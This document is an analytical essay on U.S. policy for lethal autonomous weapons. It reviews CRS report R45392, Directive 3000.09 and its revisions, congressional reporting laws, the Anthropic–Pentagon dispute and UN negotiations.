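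The argument is weakest in assuming that the machine must make all these judgments. R45392 seems to share this assumption when it states that an autonomous weapon "must be able to distinguish targets appropriately". The directive, however, places the legal duties on the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon. In the open ocean, a commander who has confirmed that no civilian ships are within range can settle both distinction and proportionality before launching an autonomous anti-ship missile. In a city, people move, so a judgment made an hour earlier may be worthless. The legal case is therefore strong against long unsupervised missions among civilians and much weaker against short ones in empty areas. The commander is also the obvious person to hold responsible, although it would be hard to blame anyone for a malfunction nobody could have foreseen.

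Governments must also review weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". A weapon fails if, for instance, it is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue that autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon fail on either ground. They think an autonomous weapon with reliable enough targeting information could pass the review, and that a ban might lead to more civilian deaths if such weapons proved more discriminating than soldiers. Tamburrini would suspend development until someone can demonstrate that the weapons comply. Both positions depend on evidence of how the weapons perform, so they disagree mainly about what militaries may build while that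 evidence is missing.

R45392 notes only in a footnote that the United States is not a party to the protocol. The United States may regard parts of the protocol as customary law, which binds even countries that never joined, and American military manuals include many of the protocol's provisions. But the Pentagon's review procedure comes from its own policies, so a later administration could change it without leaving a treaty. The 2017 directive required a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

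### The ethical arguments

One of the objections that would remain even if autonomous weapons obeyed the law is that governments will go to war more readily when robots take the risks. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, warned in 2013 that the public might lose interest in such wars and leave them to the state as a mostly financial or diplomatic matter. Anderson and Waxman reply that critics said the same about drones and high-altitude bombing, and could say it of anything that protects troops. The danger therefore isn't unique to autonomous weapons, though it could still be serious. A remotely driven robot tank would raise the same worry, so a ban on autonomous targeting would do little about it.

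Another argument concerns compassion. Human Rights Watch and its partners suggested in 2012 that a robot might shoot a child who pointed a gun at it. This could be lawful, but a soldier might hold fire. Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that soldiers also kill out of fear, panic and revenge, which a machine doesn't feel. R45392 gives no evidence of how often soldiers show mercy or commit crimes in anger, so readers can't tell which effect is larger. The US government made a more testable claim in a March 2018 paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's primer, that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

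Heyns went further, arguing that a machine's decision to kill could be inherently arbitrary and so violate the right to life. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied that victims have no reason to care whether the threat comes from a manned or an unmanned weapon. Testing a weapon's accuracy could not resolve this disagreement. Anyone who agrees with Heyns will find the directive's standard too weak, because a commander who decides to deploy a weapon in an area has not decided to kill a particular person.

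One problem with keeping a person in the loop is that people tend to trust a computer's conclusions over their own senses and instincts, a habit known as automation bias. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger jet. William Galston of the Brookings Institution, whom R45392 cites, wrote that the crew had the final say and there were signs that the aircraft was civilian, but that no one was willing to challenge the computer. This is a brief account of a complicated event, and one case can't show how common the failure is.

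A weapon shouldn't be judged only by whether a human approves each shot. A soldier who has three seconds to accept or reject a target on a screen is formally in the loop, but may exercise less judgment than a commander who spends an hour studying an area before releasing an autonomous weapon. The directive's requirements for training and a readable interface address part of this problem, but they can't give an operator more time.

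### The 2023 revision and the order for a new one

The Pentagon had expected to finish a substantive update in late 2017 but did not issue it until January 25, 2023. Garamone (2023) reported in the official news item *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that "the core of the directive remains unchanged". Human Rights Watch agreed that the changes were not radical and considered the new text an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The review procedure, however, changed in several ways.

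| | 2017 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves development | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and research; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Who approves fielding | The same officials as for development | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Who may waive review in urgent need | Deputy defense secretary, but not for the legal review | Deputy defense secretary, with no exception for the legal review |
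| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Defense of manned bases and crewed vehicles, but not against people | Also defense of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles; equipment targets only |

A flow chart in the new version shows that a service may develop or field an autonomous weapon if the officials approve it, but not otherwise, so the directive is hard to read as a ban.

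The exemption for unmanned vehicles matters most to ground forces. An armed robot could use a supervised automatic gun to shoot down approaching drones without senior review. The exemption doesn't cover enemy soldiers on foot, but its wording isn't limited to incoming fire, so it might also cover an enemy vehicle that threatens the robot.

The wider waiver may make little difference, because the services must still arrange legal reviews under other rules. Some requirements became stricter. A weapon must now stay within the geographic area, as well as the time frame, that its commander intended. Its technology must also be auditable, and operators must be able to shut down AI that behaves in unintended ways.

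Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review. The Pentagon was still disclosing little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The Pentagon doesn't publish its decisions about particular weapons, which would show what the phrase means in practice.

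On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another update to Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until about September 3, to complete it and required a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That definition sounds closer to supervising a weapon than to approving each shot. The memorandum also orders the national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, and officials in a hurry could count senior review among them. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote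 to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce those risks if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The update was still pending in late July, when Tan wrote about the definitions. No new version appears to have come out by early December, three months after the deadline. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some guidance may not be public. The latest public version dates from January 2023 and allows autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them.

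## The seven questions for Congress

R45392 ends with seven questions that its authors thought Congress might take up:

1. Would an assessment of other countries' military robots and AI, and of their effect on American ground forces, help policymakers?
2. Should the United States develop fully autonomous weapons for its ground forces?
3. How will those forces counter foreign robots and AI?
4. How should the Pentagon and the services work with private companies?
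5. What problems will the technology create for staffing, recruiting, training and careers?
6. What role should Congress play in the legal and ethical debate on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)?
7. What role should the United States play in any international effort to regulate them?

### Foreign robots and the pressure to follow

The first three questions depend on what other countries are building. In its argument for American autonomous weapons, R45392 says that rivals may field ground weapons that choose their own targets, because their governments may care less about the moral and legal objections, and that combat against such machines may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. An army that insisted on human approval would then lose, so the United States may feel compelled to build the same weapons. R45392 calls this outcome "possible if not likely".

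The report's own evidence gives the first premise little support. In 2016 Russia showed the Vikhr, an unmanned combat vehicle based on a crewed infantry carrier, with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and six antitank missiles. The smaller Uran-9 has the same type of cannon and four antitank missiles, and Russia reported in 2018 that it had tested the vehicle in Syria. Operators control both vehicles remotely, from up to 10 kilometers away for the Vikhr and 3 for the Uran-9, so neither is an example of a robot that picks its own targets. Russia's goal of a 30 percent robotic force by 2030 also counted remotely controlled machines.

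R45392's evidence on China consists mostly of statements of ambition. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who led the Chinese military's science and technology commission, expected AI to bring about a "profound military revolution". The report also cites accounts of Chinese unmanned aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles, but it doesn't identify a Chinese ground weapon that selects targets. The two foreign weapons in its survey that come closest to full autonomy, the SGR-A1 sentry gun and the Brimstone missile, belong to American allies.

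Rivals could still field lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) quickly. New software might let a remotely driven vehicle choose targets without changing its appearance. Foreign intelligence services could easily miss this, which is a good reason for the assessment in the first question. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service was still suggesting that Congress ask how far competitors had got with LAWS and whether the United States was investing enough in defenses against them.

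The premise about speed is sound for incoming missiles and shells, but the Pentagon's directive already let the services build supervised automatic defenses against those. The premise is less convincing for a robot driving toward a trench at walking pace, since an operator usually has time to look at a screen. It is harder to judge when two armored vehicles meet at a crossroads, because the first to fire may win.

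Jamming is probably a better argument for autonomy on the ground. If an enemy jams the radio link to a remotely driven robot, the robot has to stop, turn back or carry on by itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer, militaries might want LAWS because these weapons could work where communications are poor or blocked. A country could therefore want autonomous ground weapons even if no rival had them.

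The war in Ukraine has shown that armies can use ground robots on a large scale. Ukraine's defense ministry counted 7,000 ground robot missions in January 2026, or more than 220 a day. In 2018, the US Army was preparing to test 64 robotic load carriers. American troops should therefore expect to meet enemy ground robots in large numbers. The Ukrainian count comes from one side in the war and combines supply runs with combat. It also doesn't show how many robots, if any, chose their own targets, so it is not evidence that the robots American troops meet will be autonomous.

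The conclusion also doesn't follow from the two premises alone. If an enemy fielded an autonomous robot tank, American soldiers could stop it with a mine, an antitank missile or a drone, none of which has to be autonomous. R45392 suggests that defenses against foreign robots may matter more than building American ones. It gives the example of a criminal group that used a swarm of small drones in 2017 to try to drive an FBI hostage rescue team out of a hidden observation post. The FBI needed a defense against those drones whether or not they were autonomous.

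Pentagon officials have argued, as R45392 does, that the United States may be compelled to develop LAWS if its competitors do. Officials in Moscow or Beijing could reason the same way about the United States, and each side could then use its suspicions of the other to justify its own program. The quality of the evidence about foreign weapons therefore matters a great deal. R45392 asks whether foreign development would be "sufficient justification" for an American program and leaves the question open.

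### Companies that object

Much of the best work on AI was happening in private companies, and R45392 warned that some might refuse to share it with the military. Its example was Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to find objects of interest in drone footage. Analysts had been searching the video by eye, and the software might let them review two or three times as much in the same time.

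Google's part in the project became public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a petition demanding that the company promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, which ran out in 2019.

The Google protest over Maven, which R45392 describes in detail, shows that military AI can provoke serious objections even when it only helps people interpret images and does not choose targets or fire at them. The report's summary nevertheless lists intelligence among the military uses that most people thought unlikely to provoke serious legal or ethical objections.

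The CRS report warned that Pentagon projects could suffer if many companies followed Google. That had not happened by July 2025, when the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google itself, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

The next big dispute was with Anthropic. According to an April 2026 Congressional Research Service account, the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to relax its rules but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might be critical to national defense, but argued that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Anthropic's Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

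The Pentagon's directive permits fully autonomous weapons with senior approval, although R45392 claimed that Pentagon policy precluded them. Anthropic was therefore refusing something the Pentagon might lawfully want.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued on March 9. A federal court in California granted it a preliminary injunction later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the government's action while the case went on.

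R45392 covered the possibility that companies would withdraw from military work. Anthropic wanted to continue that work with two exceptions, but the government pushed the company out. This changes the fourth question for Congress. Members who want the military to have the best commercial AI must now also consider whether a supplier may limit how the military uses it, and whether the Pentagon may punish a supplier that does.

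### Soldiers, technicians and spare drivers

The claim that robots will reduce the need for soldiers may be wrong, because unmanned systems can require more people to support them. This is called the autonomy paradox. Mick Ryan imagines a battlegroup in 2030 with 300 soldiers and "several thousand" robots. If that means 3,000 robots, there would be ten for each soldier, even if commanders, medics and mechanics all worked as operators. That would be a large change from 2018, when each ground robot still needed its own operator.

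Ryan expected some of the displaced soldiers to stay in the Army. He thought robots could do much of the work of artillery and engineer units, which might free hundreds of people for intelligence, planning, training and command. The new mix of jobs might cost more, so Congress can't assume that a smaller combat unit means a smaller payroll.

R45392 also asks how much "human backup" the services should keep in case the machines fail. If a convoy commander must keep nine drivers at the base to back up nine driverless trucks, the Army still has to recruit, train and pay them, so the driverless trucks may make the convoy safer but save little money.

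The people the Army does need will be harder to find. Most enlisted recruits have a high school diploma and most new officers have a bachelor's degree, while private companies compete hard for anyone with advanced training in AI. The military career path is another obstacle. People usually join at the lowest rank and earn promotion by leading larger and larger groups, which can take a good programmer away from programming. R45392 suggests letting specialists enter at a higher rank, as military doctors do, or giving them a technical career with fewer leadership posts, though it leaves open whether the medical model would suit robotics.

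In October 2026 the Army inducted its first ten robotics technicians (job code 390A). They are warrant officers, a group of ranks for technical specialists. Fletcher (2026) reported in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* that the technicians will program, build and repair robotic systems and work out how to use them in combat. The job grew out of a 2024 special operations plan to train experts in autonomous systems. The Army made it a separate specialty because special forces soldiers already had too much to master. Chief Warrant Officer Jerry Brown explained that robotics couldn't be "an additional hat" for a member of an existing team.

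The new job resembles the technical career path that R45392 described, although Fletcher's account does not connect the two. It also fits the autonomy paradox, since the Army found that robots created enough work to need their own specialists. But ten people in special operations are a very small sample. A better test would compare the total staffing of two similar units, one with robots and one without, including the mechanics and instructors who support them from elsewhere.

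### What Congress has required

On the sixth question, Congress has mostly chosen to demand information. Three annual defense authorization acts contain reporting duties on autonomous weapons, which the Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer summarizes:

| Act | Section | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 | 251 | Tell the defense committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09, and explain it |
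| Fiscal year 2025 | 1066 | Report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of LAWS |
| Fiscal year 2026 | 1061 | Notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive |

The primer doesn't connect these laws to R45392, and the first law came five years after that report. The laws do fill real gaps. Under section 251, for example, Hegseth will have to explain the rewrite that Trump ordered in June 2026. Under section 1061, members of Congress should learn when the deputy defense secretary skips the senior review of a weapon. But the reports go to Congress, so the public may never see them, and none of the three duties prevents the Pentagon from building or using a weapon.

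In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service outlined stronger options for Congress: writing the directive's requirements into law, requiring more notifications, or restricting money for autonomous weapons. Writing the directive into law would prevent a defense secretary from loosening it alone, but would also preserve its process for approving weapons. Of the three options, only restricting money could stop a weapon.

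The Senate Armed Services Committee took the first route in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, which it finished on June 10, 2026. The Arms Control Association reported that the draft would make the directive's review process law and require designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control if something went wrong. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The draft would forbid using AI or autonomy in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

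The supervision rule could matter more than the broad phrases about judgment. A commander can exercise judgment before launching a missile that searches for ships beyond radio range, but nobody can supervise it or take control once it is out of contact. A strict reading of the rule would prohibit such a missile, while a loose one might require only that it carry equipment for supervision and control when a link is available. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it probably didn't intend a broad prohibition.

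Enforcement is another problem. The draft has the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Most of the text came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text also includes much of a bill that Senator Mark Kelly wrote with a House colleague. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly wanted to guarantee that humans keep authority over lethal force. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argued in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the Senate's efforts still left important gaps in the protection of civilians.

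Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, compared the House and Senate bills and found the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate more inclined to impose reporting requirements. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's. According to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, Democrats in both chambers were objecting to the war in Iran, so the votes are little evidence of how much support there is for rules on autonomous weapons.

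The matter was still open on October 22, when the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged members to put strong safeguards into the final act. By December 4, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add limits on AI chip sales to China and were expected to release the combined bill within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than half a century, so it will probably pass this one. It was not yet clear whether the combined bill would include the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons.

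### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. R45392 describes a formal meeting of experts in November 2017 that failed to prepare the way for negotiating an addition to the treaty. Russia strongly opposed any restrictions, but participants broadly agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons.

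R45392 lists five ways for people to exercise meaningful human control over a weapon. They can define the targets, wait to activate the weapon until they understand what it will attack, confirm the targets it selects, confirm each decision to fire, and switch it off if it malfunctions. A weapon whose operator has to confirm every shot is semi-autonomous, while one whose operator only defines the targets and can switch it off may be autonomous. Two governments could therefore both endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about whether to allow the second kind.

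The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations, wanted lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) banned before anyone fielded them. Its model was the campaign against landmines, which helped bring about the Ottawa Convention and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. That precedent is encouraging in that the landmine campaign got a treaty without every major military power agreeing, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Landmines were also easy to identify and had already injured many people, whereas governments still have no agreed definition of LAWS.

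The European Parliament backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in a nonbinding resolution in September 2018, while France and Germany did not support a total prohibition. By March 2026, about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations had called for a ban. The United States did not support one. In November 2023, it issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 countries had endorsed a year later.

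According to R45392, the United States could take an active role, a passive role or no role in any effort to regulate LAWS. The Pentagon worried about how a ban would affect its own programs, but R45392 noted that the restrictions could also limit other countries. A treaty would therefore be most useful to the United States if its rivals joined and other governments could check that they were complying. Checking would be difficult if a software update can make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous.

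The UN expert group has considered proposals for both political declarations and regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer. The group works by consensus, so any government that opposes binding rules, as Russia did in 2017, can block them.
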